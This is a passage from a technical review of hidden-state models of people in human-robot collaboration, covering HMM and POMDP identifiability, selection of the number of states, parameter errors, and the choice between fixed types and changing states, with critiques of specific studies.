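Expectation maximisation produces a full set of probabilities from any log, even one far too short to determine them. Adding participants usually helps, but not if two different sets of probabilities predict exactly the same responses, because then no amount of data can show which set is right. A model is identifiable if this cannot happen, meaning that the exact probability of every possible sequence of responses would be enough to work out the parameters. This test assumes that the model is true and does not check whether real people behave like it.

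### States have no names

Strictly speaking, no model with hidden states is identifiable. Swapping "high" and "low" in every table of the trust model leaves the likelihood of every log unchanged, which statisticians call label switching. A model with r states has r! equivalent versions, so there are 2 for two trust levels and 24 for four states. All of them make the same predictions, so most identifiability results ignore the order of the states. But two runs of EM can return the same model with its states in a different order, and averaging their parameters without first matching the states would give meaningless values.

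Label switching also means that researchers have to name the states themselves. In the object-collection study, "high trust" is the state in which supervisors rely on the robot more, which seems a fair description. The choice is less obvious with four states, which Zahedi and colleagues labelled from non-prosocial to high-prosocial based on the fitted transitions and how stable each state was. They then gave the planner a larger reward for the states with higher labels, so a wrong label would have made it steer people towards the wrong state. Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* that a reward tied to named states requires outside information to match the fitted states to the names, such as a response known to be typical of one state. *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021) notes that in finance, one can tell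 which state is the rising market and which is the falling one.

### How long a log has to be

Apart from the names, how many responses per person are enough? Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, give an answer for hidden Markov models without inputs. Their theorem assumes that the number of hidden states r is known and that the hidden state starts in its long-run distribution. If there are κ possible responses, the probabilities of all sequences of 2k + 1 consecutive responses determine the parameters, up to the names of the states, whenever

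(k + κ − 1 choose κ − 1) ≥ r

The left-hand side is the number of different tallies that k responses can produce. With yes/no responses, κ is 2 and there are k + 1 tallies, one for each possible number of yeses from 0 to k. So k must be at least r − 1, and the sequence needs 2r − 1 responses, which is three responses for two hidden states and seven for four.

The proof uses the fact that, given the hidden state in the middle of the sequence, the earlier responses, the middle response and the later responses are independent of each other. Their joint probabilities therefore form a three-way table with one hidden class for each of the r states. By a theorem Kruskal published in the 1970s, such a table can be split into its classes in only one way if three numbers, each measuring how well one group of responses separates the classes, add up to at least 2r + 2. A single yes/no response can contribute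 at most 2, so the earlier and later groups must each contribute r, the maximum.

The result holds generically, which means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of parameters. One exception is when two states have identical response probabilities. Real parameters are very unlikely to fall exactly on an exception, but if they are close to one, identifying the states takes far more data. On easy objects, for example, supervisors in the trust model rely on the robot almost equally often at both trust levels. A log of easy objects alone would in principle identify the two levels, but it would have to be enormous.

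The condition is sufficient but not necessary. According to *Learning Overcomplete HMMs* (2017), the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 16 states and yes/no responses, its proof uses a window of 17 responses, compared with 31 from the formula 2r − 1. Under Allman and colleagues' assumptions, a four-state model needs at least five yes/no responses, and seven are enough. Four are too few because the model has 16 free parameters, while four responses have 16 possible sequences and therefore only 15 free probabilities.

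The known guarantees are much weaker without the assumption about the starting distribution. *The Hidden Markov Ising Model with Exogenous Covariates* (2026) quotes a theorem by Alexandrovich and colleagues that holds for any starting distribution but requires (2r + 1)(r² − 2r + 2) + 1 responses, or 91 for four states. This number, too, is sufficient but may not be necessary. In *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, Zubia and Jansen (2026) observe that most published conditions are only sufficient, so a model's failure to meet them does not settle whether it is identifiable. They prove that a computer can always decide whether a given hidden Markov model is identifiable, but that the problem is hard in the worst case.

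Richer responses shorten the log needed. With four kinds of response instead of two, the formula requires three consecutive responses to identify four states. *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) shows that three consecutive responses are enough for any number of states, as long as the transition matrix has full rank and no state's response distribution is a weighted sum of the others'. Four states with yes/no responses cannot meet the second condition, but response times could. An experimenter who cannot add rounds might therefore learn more by recording how quickly people help as well as whether they do.

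### People who differ and people who change

Suppose half the people in a study help the robot with probability 0.9 in every round, the other half help with probability 0.1, and nobody changes. Suppose instead that everyone moves between a mood in which they always help and one in which they never do. They start in either mood with equal probability and switch with probability 0.18 after each round.

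| Pattern of responses | Fixed types | Changing moods |
|---|---|---|
| Helps in both of two rounds | 41% | 41% |
| Helps in neither | 41% | 41% |
| Helps in exactly one | 18% | 18% |
| Helps, refuses, helps again over three rounds | 4.5% | 1.6% |

After two rounds the populations look identical. A third round separates them, as the theorem leads one to expect for two states, though among 540 people the last row differs by only about 15 people (24 against 9). Which population a robot is dealing with matters a great deal, because its behaviour could make people more helpful only in the second.

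People probably differ in their habits, and their attitudes probably also change during the task. A model that uses one set of probabilities for everyone can't represent differences in habit separately, so its estimates of the hidden state reflect them too. A cautious supervisor who intervenes throughout the task looks like one who lost trust early and never regained it. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted one set of probabilities to the pooled logs of all 33 supervisors, and in their model low trust always stays low after the robot succeeds with an easy object. Some of that persistence may be habitual caution that has little to do with what the robot did.

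Zahedi and colleagues' regression of helping on the robot's behaviour includes a separate baseline for each participant, but their POMDP does not. The POMDP's four states could in principle compensate by splitting into two for generally helpful people and two for generally unhelpful ones, with no transitions between the pairs. If the fitted model does this only partly, a planner using it will treat some lasting differences between people as changes the robot can cause. Giving each person a baseline in the POMDP would address the problem, but three responses are hardly enough to estimate both a baseline and a changing state.

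### What the robot's actions add

In these studies, each robot action has its own transition table, so there is more to estimate, but the responses to different actions can also help distinguish hidden states. Two hidden states that lead to the same response after one action may lead to different responses after another, as with easy and hard objects in the trust model. Shaw, Manderson and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability*, use these differences to recover some models that have more hidden states than kinds of response.

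They also show where it stops working by constructing two models, each with three hidden states, two of which produce the same responses whatever the agent does. A particular action leads from one of these two states back to the third with probability 0.5 in the first model and 0.475 in the second. Yet both models give identical probabilities for every sequence of responses under every sequence of actions, so nobody could tell from a log which model produced it. The same could happen with a supervisor who has two kinds of distrust that both lead to the same interventions.

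Even when a model is identifiable, it can fit the data well with the wrong parameters. In Shaw and colleagues' simulations, EM consistently found models that predicted future responses well but had the wrong transition and observation probabilities. Zhang and colleagues bound the parameter error of any fitted model whose likelihood is close to the true model's, however it was found. The error shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the amount of data, so halving it takes about four times as many observations. The bound requires that the hidden state keeps visiting all its values, the robot takes every action reasonably often, and the states leave distinguishable traces in the responses. When there are more states than kinds of response, past responses must also carry enough information about the present state. Without that condition, some models require a number of observations that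 grows exponentially with the number of states.

In the object-collection study, the robot asked for help at random, as this theory recommends. In the helping study, each participant met a robot that either always or never helped, and either always or never signalled when it was trapped. The data therefore include nobody whom the robot helped once and then never again. Only the Markov assumption lets the fitted model predict what such a person would do.

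### Counting the helping study

Zahedi and colleagues had three yes/no responses from each of 540 people, or 1,620 in all. Their model has four hidden states and four robot actions. Each action has a transition table with four rows of three free probabilities, which gives 48 parameters. The chance that a person helps depends on the state and on whether there is a signal, which adds 8, and the starting distribution adds 3. The total is 59 free parameters, with about 27 responses per parameter.

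This ratio makes the data look more informative than they are, because each person's log is one of only eight patterns. The theorem requires seven consecutive responses, so it does not cover the study. The variety of conditions makes up for some of the shortfall. Six schedules for who got trapped when, combined with four types of robot behaviour, gave 24 groups. In each group the eight patterns have seven free frequencies, so the data supply at most 168 numbers to determine 59 parameters.

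Counting parameters and frequencies therefore leaves identifiability possible but does not establish it. Allman and colleagues cite a model with 14 parameters and 15 free frequencies whose parameters are still not identifiable, because the frequencies can vary in only 13 independent ways. The frequencies here are also uncertain, because the groups average 22 or 23 people. All six schedules end with the robot trapped, so nobody could observe any effect of its last signal, which leaves four useful transitions per person. For a robot that refuses to help, the 199 participants in the relevant conditions provide 398 transitions from which to estimate 12 probabilities, and the states before and after each transition are hidden.

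One simple check is to compare the best few of the 30 EM runs. If they reach almost the same likelihood with clearly different parameters, even after the states are matched across runs, the log does not determine those parameters. Another check is the curvature of the log-likelihood at the best fit. If the log-likelihood is flat in some direction, the parameters can change in that direction with little effect on the predictions.

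### How many states?

The theorem of Allman and colleagues assumes that the number of states is known. *Nonparametric identification and maximum likelihood estimation for hidden Markov model* (2014) proves that, under certain conditions, the full distribution of an unlimited sequence of responses also determines this number. With finite data, the modeler has to decide how much the fit must improve to justify adding another state.

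Zahedi and colleagues chose four states because that model had the highest log-likelihood. If likelihood is measured on the data used for fitting and EM always finds the true optimum, this rule will always pick the largest model tried. Comparing likelihoods on people left out of the fit would be a sound way to choose the number of states, but the researchers do not describe doing this.

The usual alternatives charge for each parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) are

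AIC = −2 log L + 2p

BIC = −2 log L + p · log n

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of observations, and the model with the lowest value wins. For this study, with n = 540 people, they require the following improvements in log-likelihood:

| Hidden states | Free parameters | Gain over two states required by AIC | Gain over two states required by BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | – | – |
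| 3 | 32 | 19 | 60 |
| 4 | 59 | 46 | 145 |
| 5 | 94 | 81 | 255 |

If the 1,620 responses are counted as the observations instead of the people, BIC requires a gain of 170 for four states. The four-state model's log-likelihood of −560.23 means that it gives each response an average probability of about 0.71 (a geometric average). For four states to have a better BIC than two, the two-state model's average would have to be below 0.65. Zahedi and colleagues do not give the two-state likelihood, so readers cannot check this.

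These criteria are rough guides here. *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models* (2017) notes that nobody has fully established that BIC finds the right number of states in hidden Markov models, even with unlimited data. *Conflict and Computation on Wikipedia* (2015) tested both criteria on artificial logs of 10,731 steps generated by a model with eight states. AIC selected eight states in 45.8% of the runs, and BIC in none. When the criteria were wrong, they usually selected too few states.

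With real data, the error often goes the other way, toward too many states. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) warns that when a model leaves out some structure in the data, AIC and BIC tend to favor extra states that compensate for it. Stable differences between people are this kind of structure. So even if the four-state model had scored best by a wide margin, that would not show that willingness to help comes in four levels.

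### Errors on the parameters

Two trust levels and 71 trials per person put the object-collection study in a much better position. Mangalindan and colleagues also report an error for each parameter:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust turns high |
|---|---|---|
| Easy object, robot succeeds | 1 ± 0.04 | 0 ± 0.09 |
| Easy object, failure or intervention | 0.29 ± 0.19 | 0 ± 0.56 |
| Easy object, robot asks for help | 1 ± 0.11 | 0 ± 0.34 |
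| Hard object, robot succeeds | 1 ± 0.04 | 0.64 ± 0.27 |
| Hard object, failure or intervention | 0.67 ± 0.07 | 0.12 ± 0.30 |
| Hard object, robot asks for help | 1 ± 0.06 | 0.13 ± 0.17 |

The largest error, 0.56, is for a rare event. Given the study's design and the observed rate of interventions, failures and interventions on easy objects should have made up only about 44 of the 2,343 trials, and the supervisor's trust was probably high in most of those. The last row, on asking for help with a hard object, matters more for the planner. The researchers suggest that asking can repair trust, but their estimate of 0.13 is smaller than its error, so the logs are also consistent with no repair.

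The formula they print for these errors is e = √diag(−H), where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the log-likelihood. It appears to lack a matrix inverse. The standard formula is

e = √diag((−H)⁻¹)

A more sharply curved log-likelihood should give a smaller error, but the printed formula, which lacks the inverse, gives a larger one. For example, the estimated probability that a trusting supervisor relies on the robot for a hard object is 0.94, based on about 500 trials. If trust were visible, the curvature would be about 500 / (0.94 × 0.06), or roughly 8,900. The printed formula would then give an error of 94, which is absurd for a probability, while the inverse gives 0.011. The reported error is 0.02, which is plausible given that trust is hidden. The researchers therefore almost certainly used the inverse but left it out of the text.

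Even the correct formula is misleading when an estimate is 0 or 1, because it assumes that the log-likelihood peaks at the estimate and falls off symmetrically on both sides. An estimate of 0 is at the edge of the possible range, so no lower values are possible, and the log-likelihood may still be sloping there. Half of the interval 0 ± 0.56 therefore lies outside the possible range. Nor can 0.56 be a real standard deviation, since a quantity confined between 0 and 1 cannot have one above 0.5.

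The error of 0.56 does reflect how little information there is. When the estimated probability is zero, n trials with visible trust give a curvature of n and an error of 1/√n, so 0.56 corresponds to about three such trials. Someone who has seen no recovery of trust in three trials can reject only probabilities above 0.63 at the usual 5% level. A better way to get an interval is to fix the probability at a series of values, refit everything else each time, and keep the values at which the likelihood stays close to its maximum. Another way is to resample whole supervisors and refit the model to each sample, which also shows how much the estimates depend on a few unusual people.

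### Spectral methods and a flexible number of states

Spectral methods avoid EM's local optima because they factor a table of observed frequencies instead of iteratively maximizing a likelihood. The table has a row for each possible past and a column for each possible future. If the past affects the future only through r hidden states, the table is the product of a matrix with r columns and a matrix with r rows, so its rank is at most r. A singular value decomposition estimates the rank, which suggests the number of states, and provides the two factors.

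The factors are enough to predict responses, but they mix the hidden states together. To separate the states, Shaw and colleagues look for the change of coordinates that makes the observation matrices of all suitable actions diagonal at once. This gives explicit transition and observation probabilities, at least for states that respond differently to some of these actions. Their guarantee assumes unlimited data from an agent that acts at random.

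Zhang and colleagues note that standard spectral methods need at least as many kinds of response as hidden states, which limits them to two states when responses are yes/no. That would be enough for the trust model, where a spectral estimate could serve as a starting point for EM, but not for the helping study. Without inputs, three yes/no responses give a table of at most two rows and four columns, or the reverse, so its rank cannot exceed two.

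The Bayesian alternative in *POMDP Model Learning for Human Robot Collaboration* by Zheng, Wu and Lin uses a prior that allows for infinitely many states, and each recording uses a subset of a shared collection. The method found six states in four recordings of drivers' hand and steering-wheel movements in a simulator. A person then had to label these states with meanings such as turning left or answering the phone.

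They also calculate how much data the transition model needs. If w is the number of observed transitions from a given state after a given action, an estimated probability is within α of the true one with confidence δ when

w ≥ (2 / α²) · ln(2 / (1 − δ))

For an error of 0.01 with 95% confidence, this formula requires 73,777 transitions for each state-action pair. Its inequality is looser than necessary, and Hoeffding's standard version requires only a quarter as many. Even for an error of 0.1, the looser formula requires 738 transitions per pair, or 11,808 for the 16 pairs in the helping study, which recorded 2,160.

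Guaranteeing a good policy takes far more data. The researchers prove that the loss from planning with the estimated model is at most ε if the transition errors are below ε / (2H²NR), where H is the number of steps, N the number of states and R the largest reward. For five steps, four states and a loss of at most a tenth of the largest reward, the errors have to be below 0.0005. By the sample-size formula, that takes about 30 million transitions per pair. This is a worst-case bound, and a planner may do well with far fewer transitions.

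The bound also depends on two assumptions that a log of yes/no responses does not satisfy. The first is that the state at each step is known, so that transitions between states can be counted. This is a reasonable approximation when a camera tracks a driver's hands, because turning the wheel looks very different from picking up a phone. The second is that the observation model is exact, a limitation that Zheng, Wu and Lin acknowledge. Trust or willingness to help has to be inferred from responses that fit several states, using an observation model estimated from the same log, so each transition carries less information than it would under these assumptions.

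## What if the hidden state is a fixed type or goal instead of a changing condition?

A supervisor who keeps stepping in may have lost trust in the robot, or may just be cautious. Some researchers build their planners on the second explanation, assuming that people differ from each other but do not change during the task. The hidden state is then a type, such as a preferred way of working, or a goal, such as the dish someone is cooking. It stays the same with probability 1 whatever the robot does, so the belief update needs only the correction step, not the prediction step.

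The robot can still learn a fixed state, but it can't change it. Its belief also recovers more slowly after an intervention, because a success no longer restores the supervisor's trust and each act of reliance counts only as evidence. In the object-collection example, one success undid almost all the effect of an intervention. Suppose instead that each supervisor is permanently either confident or cautious, and that the two types rely on the robot for hard objects with the same probabilities as before. After an intervention, the belief that the supervisor is confident falls from 0.82 to 0.32, and it takes three acts of reliance in a row to bring it back above 0.82.

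### Learning types from demonstrations

In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) learned types from people working on a box held by an industrial robot. The person brushes one side of the box, as if refinishing its surface, and the robot moves and tilts the box into a comfortable position for the person. Fifteen people demonstrated the task by choosing both their own actions and the robot's, so each demonstration is a sequence of alternating human and robot actions.

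The researchers first cluster the sequences with hard expectation maximisation (EM). Each type is a table of probabilities for which action follows which, so it describes how the person and the robot respond to each other. The algorithm starts with random tables and assigns each sequence to the table that gives it the highest probability. It then recomputes each table by counting the transitions in the sequences assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Suppose a sequence has probability 0.003 under one type and 0.002 under another. If the types are equally common, ordinary EM would split the sequence's counts 60 to 40, while hard EM gives all of them to the first type.

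This simplifies the computation but discards the uncertainty. It also makes estimates of zero more harmful, since a single transition that has not yet appeared in a cluster can exclude a sequence that otherwise fits it well. The researchers kept adding clusters until another one no longer made the sequences within each cluster much more alike. They ended up with four types, which differed in whether the box went left or right and whether the robot tilted and lowered it.

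The next step gives each type a reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The researchers describe each state by a list of features φ(s) and add up the discounted features along a demonstration:

μ = E[Σ_t γ^t · φ(s_t)]

Here γ is the discount factor, and the average runs over all demonstrations of one type. The algorithm repeatedly generates a reward, computes the best policy for it and adds that policy to a collection. It stops when some mixture of these policies has nearly the same μ as the demonstrators. The researchers then keep only the reward of the policy with the largest weight in the mixture. Because the close match comes from the whole mixture, the policy for this one reward may match the demonstrations less well.

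Finally, the robot plans with the type as its only hidden variable. The model is a mixed-observability Markov decision process (MOMDP), a POMDP in which part of the state is visible. The box has 726 combinations of position and tilt, so four types give 2,904 states, but the belief consists of only four probabilities, one for each type. The researchers manually specified the observation model, which connects hand movements to types, so the demonstrations supplied the types and their rewards but not the probabilities the robot uses to recognise a type.

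In the experiment, 36 new participants worked with the robot under three conditions. The robot followed their spoken commands for moving the box, used the learned planner, or used a planner whose types and rewards an expert had written after watching the demonstrations. The researchers analyzed data from 30 participants, after excluding two who left questions unanswered and four chosen at random to keep the groups equal. Participants agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions when it used either planner than when it followed spoken commands. They also rated the robot as more responsive with the learned planner than with the expert's (p = 0.01), but not significantly more responsive than with spoken commands (p = 0.20).

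The task took an average of 103 seconds with the learned planner, 107 with commands and 111 with the expert's planner, but these differences were not significant. Times varied far less with the learned planner (standard deviation 8 seconds) than with commands (33 seconds). A later breakdown by where the person stood suggests why. Commands were faster in the far-left position, where a few simple movements were enough. The learned planner was faster in two other positions, and several people said they had trouble working out how the box should move. No participant worked with an automatic robot that ignored types, so the experiment cannot show how much the type inference contributed.

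### Adaptability as a fixed number

A robot that learns and follows a person's preferences will use a poor strategy if the person prefers one. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) wanted a robot that could lead people to a better strategy. In their main example, a person and a robot called HERB carry a table out of a room. They can turn the table so that the robot faces the door, which gives its sensor a clear view, or faces away from it. If they push in different directions, the table does not move.

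The researchers call each way of doing the task a mode. In their bounded-memory adaptation model, a person who sees the robot following a different mode switches to it with probability α and otherwise keeps to their own. α is the person's adaptability, which differs between people but is constant for each person. Memory is bounded because the person uses only the last k steps to judge which modes they and the robot are following.

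The robot considers five values of α and starts by giving them equal probability. Each time the person holds out, it multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − α, and each time they switch, it multiplies by α instead. It then rescales the probabilities so they add up to 1. The table leaves out the model's small allowance for random actions.

| What the person has done | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 | Chance of switching next time |
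|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Held out once | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Held out twice | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Held out three times | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Switched at the first chance | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

Every disagreement wastes time, so the robot insists only while there is a reasonable chance that the person will switch, and otherwise gives way. The robot can change which way people turn the table, but not how adaptable they are.

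The length of the memory, k, mattered. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers set k to 1. In 23% of the cases, the person and the robot kept changing direction at the same time, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. When the person went back to their original direction, the robot had just been pushing that way, so it wrongly inferred that the person was adapting. The researchers used k = 3 in the main study.

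The main study ran online, using videos of the robot, with 69 participants who had initially preferred the worse direction. Of those who worked with the adaptive robot, 57% ended up turning the table the robot's way, compared with 26% of those whose robot used cross-training, a method in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference. The reported test (p = 0.036, 46 people) implies that these percentages were 13 of 23 people and 6 of 23. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because p would be about 0.07 with the usual correction for small samples.

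A third group worked with a robot that never gave way, so everyone in it had to adapt to finish. They agreed less strongly that "HERB is trustworthy" than the group with the adaptive robot (p = 0.048). Trust in the adaptive robot was no worse than trust in the cross-trained one, within a margin of half a point on a five-point scale. Satisfaction with the team did not differ significantly between the adaptive robot and the one that never gave way.

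Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues (2017) obtained similar results in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, where people used a joystick to steer a real robot arm towards one of two bottles. The robot could not observe which bottle the person wanted, so the goal was a second hidden variable and, unlike adaptability, could change during the task. In the last of three trials, 9 of 16 people went along with the mutual-adaptation robot's choice, while only 2 of 17 changed goals at any point with a robot that always followed them. People trusted the mutual-adaptation robot more than one that ignored the joystick, and their trust in it did not differ significantly from trust in the robot that always followed.

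### Is adaptability really fixed?

Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa tested this assumption in two further experiments. In the first, 43 people carried the table in two rounds, with the robot's belief reset in between. The researchers expected that people who had not adapted in the first round would trust the robot more after it yielded to them, and so be more willing to adapt in the second. Their trust rose, but only 13% of them adapted in the second round. Everyone who had adapted in the first round did so again.

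This could reflect experience rather than a stable trait. People who held out had learned that holding out works, and they also became more confident that they could complete the task. The second experiment supports this explanation. Fifty-eight people carried the table with the robot and then met it in a hallway, where either the person or the robot had to change sides. Of those who had held out with the table, 79% held out again, while only 50% of those who had adapted did so again. Some of those who held out again said they did so because the robot had given way before.

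A separate group of 65 people did the hallway task without carrying a table first, and 48% of them adapted. Among the people who had carried the table, those who had adapted to the robot during that task adapted in the hallway about as often as the separate group, and those who had held out adapted much less often, at 21%. If adaptability were a fixed trait, the rate for people who had held out would be clearly below 48%, as it was, but the rate for people who had adapted would be clearly above it. The overall rate would also stay at about 48%, since carrying a table would not change anyone, but the figures that Nikolaidis and colleagues report imply that only about 37% of the 58 people who had carried the table adapted in the hallway.

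The gap between 37% and 48% is small enough to be due to chance, but the comments fit the pattern. By giving way to stubborn people, the robot may have taught them to be stubborn, which a model with a fixed α cannot represent. A planner using such a model would underestimate the downside of giving way if it had to work with the same person again.

### Compliance estimated during the task

*Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) estimates a similar hidden quantity, the probability that a person complies when the robot intervenes, without collecting any data on people beforehand. Participants steered a simulated robot across a frozen lake with hidden slippery squares. The person and the robot each knew only part of the map, with errors, and the robot could intervene by stopping a move or replacing it with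 one of its own.

The belief starts as a uniform distribution and then keeps count. After c acts of compliance and r refusals, the estimated probability of compliance is

(c + 1) / (c + r + 2)

If someone complied three times out of four, their estimated compliance is 4/6, or 0.67. The researchers describe compliance as a state that changes during the interaction, but a plain count weights the first response as much as the latest one. If a person complies ten times and then refuses five times in a row, the estimate is still 11/17, or 0.65. Giving older responses less weight would be a simple way to make the estimate reflect such a change.

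In the final study, 25 people scored more points with this planner than with a fixed rule for intervening, and 68% liked working with it best. They also reported more trust. Natarajan and colleagues write in the main text that people found the robot more likeable too, but in the supplement to their revised version they report no significant difference from the fixed rule. The planner also looked further ahead than the rule, so the human study does not show how much the compliance estimate contributed. The comparison is cleaner with simulated users, where the planner scored about 80 points on the full-sized map, against 18 for the same kind of search without a model of the user. But the researchers programmed those users to have a compliance rate, which is what the planner estimates.

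### Strategies without names

In all these models, a designer can describe the hidden variable in words. A neural network can instead learn what information about a partner to keep. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020), an encoder network compresses the record of the last interaction into a short list of numbers, called the latent strategy. A decoder network then predicts from these numbers what the robot will experience in the next interaction. Training the two networks together forces the numbers to capture whatever in the partner's behaviour affects the robot, and the robot's policy takes them as an input.

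The partner's strategy stays constant within an interaction but can change between interactions in response to what the robot did. The robot can therefore learn to influence its partner without anyone having to define trust or adaptability. The researchers showed this in simulations and a game of air hockey. The robot learns by reinforcement learning from repeated interactions, which are much easier to arrange with simulated partners than with people.

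The numbers in a latent strategy have no direct meaning. If someone rescaled or mixed them and adjusted the other networks to match, every prediction would stay the same. This is a more severe version of label switching, where the fitted states remain separate and a researcher can name them by looking at their tables. A researcher can check whether the numbers relate to questionnaire answers, but nothing in the training guarantees that they do. It would also be hard to tell whether the robot had learned to win someone's cooperation or to exploit a weakness.

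Other systems leave out even the latent strategy. In deep Q-learning, a network learns the value of each action directly from what it observes, including the user's input, so any inference about the person's goal stays implicit. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) compared such a system with their own, which keeps an explicit belief over goals. Twelve people steered a cursor past obstacles to one of several targets. They succeeded in 72.1% of trials without help, 89.8% with deep Q-learning and 98.3% with the explicit-belief system. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the explicit goals may explain only part of the gap.

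### Training the belief and the policy together

Farhadi and colleagues' system, BRACE, blends the person's input with the action of an expert controller. Its policy sets the expert's share based on the full belief over goals and how close the obstacles are. In the cursor study, this share averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. BRACE computes the belief using Bayes' rule and a model in which people usually push towards their goal. The researchers first fitted this model to 1,968 cursor movements with known goals. The fitted model then identified the right goal by the halfway point in 91.2% of 194 new movements.

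They then trained the belief and the policy together, so that poor results on the task also changed how the belief was computed. The success rate was 94.9% with joint training, compared with 81.5% when the belief model was frozen after its first fit. The researchers explain that a belief can be statistically accurate and still make the controller help at the wrong moments. Their timing results cast some doubt on this comparison, because a version whose policy received no information about the goal took 3.96 seconds per trial, slightly less than the 4.13 seconds with the frozen belief. An accurate belief should not be worse than none, so the frozen version may have been poorly tuned.

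Joint training also makes the belief harder to interpret. Each probability still refers to a named goal, but the training rewards probabilities that lead to good control, even if they are less accurate. A belief of 0.8 in one target may no longer mean that the person is heading there in 80% of such cases. Part of the training still uses the known goals, which should limit this loss of accuracy. An engineer who wanted to show the belief to users would have to check its accuracy again after training.

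### Goals from actions and language

A fixed list of goals is reasonable for targets on a screen, but not for a kitchen. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to generate the possible goals. The person says something like "I want a quick Italian dinner" and starts cooking. After each action, the language model updates a list of possible dishes and scores how well each fits what the person has said and done. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty, measured as the entropy of its belief, exceeds a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then declines.

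The open-ended version needs no training on the task because its knowledge of cooking comes from general-purpose language models. For comparison, the researchers also built a version limited to 30 known recipes, with a classifier trained on 300,000 simulated action sequences. They tested the system in 967 simulated interactions and three real ones with members of their research group. With the larger language model, the system made 3.1 mistakes per interaction, compared with 13.4 for an earlier method that infers goals from dialogue alone.

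The clarifying questions account for most of the gain in recognising the goal. Without them, the system's best guess was right 57.5% of the time, close to the earlier method's 56.7%. With about two questions per interaction, this rose to 78.9% with the larger model. The paper also reports that the last wrong guess came 6–7% of the way through an interaction. That is inconsistent with more than a fifth of the guesses being wrong, so at least one of these figures must be an error or measure something different from what the paper describes.

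The inferred goal is easy to understand because it is the name of a dish, but the scores behind it are not. Ghose and colleagues acknowledge that using language models as judges makes the system variable and opaque. They also assume that the goal stays fixed, so they did not test what happens when someone switches to another dish, for example after running out of tomatoes.

### When is a fixed type enough?

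A fixed type is enough when the task is short and the robot's behaviour is unlikely to change what it is trying to infer. This is usually true when the robot is inferring which side of a box someone wants to work on or which target they are steering towards. The model needs a changing state when the robot's actions affect how the person will respond later and those responses matter for the task. For example, a dropped object can make a supervisor step in for the next ten trials, and a planner that assumes fixed types would attribute those interventions to the supervisor's type rather than to the drop.

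If it is unclear whether the hidden state is fixed or changing, allowing for a little change may be a precaution that loses little performance. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) had an agent infer the reliability of a simulated adviser whose reliability was constant. In a game about collecting rocks, the agent with a poor adviser scored 23.6 points when it correctly assumed that reliability never changes and 23.3 when it assumed a 5% chance of change at every step. In a pursuit game, it did equally well under both assumptions.

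Data can help to decide whether the hidden state is fixed or changing, but a simple trend over time is misleading. In the adaptability table, the chance that someone switches falls from 50% to 25%, 17% and 12% as they keep holding out, even though nobody in that model becomes more stubborn. The more adaptable people switch early, so those still holding out are increasingly the stubborn ones. A researcher who pooled everyone's data could easily mistake the falling chance of switching for a change of attitude.

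The order of each person's responses is more informative. If types are fixed and every round presents the same situation, the order is irrelevant, so "helps, helps, refuses" should be as common as "helps, refuses, helps". In the earlier example of people with changing moods, the first pattern is more common, at 7.4% against 1.6%.

Such a difference would show that people change, but not that the robot caused it, since they might get tired or learn the task. To find out, researchers would have to randomise the robot's early behaviour and then put everyone in the same situation. In the table and hallway experiment, whether the robot gave way depended on how stubborn the person was, so the effect of its giving way can't be separated from the effect of their stubbornness. If a coin toss had decided whether the robot gave way, and stubbornness were a fixed trait, both groups should have behaved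 the same way in the hallway.

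## How does a robot turn a belief about a person into an action?

A robot that has estimated its supervisor's trust still has to decide whether to try the next object or ask for help. It chooses using a belief-space policy, a rule that assigns an action to each combination of belief and visible circumstances. To find a good policy, a planner computes the value of each belief, which is the total discounted reward the robot can expect from there if it acts as well as possible.

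### The Bellman equation over beliefs

The value of a belief b satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(b) = max_a [ R(b, a) + γ · Σ_o P(o | b, a) · V(b_(a,o)) ]

The first term, R(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) · R(s, a), is the immediate reward the robot expects from action a, averaged over its belief about the person. P(o | b, a) = Σ_s b(s) · P(o | s, a) is the probability of response o to action a under that belief, and b_(a,o) is the robot's belief after it sees that response and applies the correction and prediction steps. The discount factor is γ, and taking the maximum over actions selects the best one. In the object-collection task, the robot also sees whether its attempt succeeded and whether the next object is easy or hard, so the sum over responses runs over these as well.

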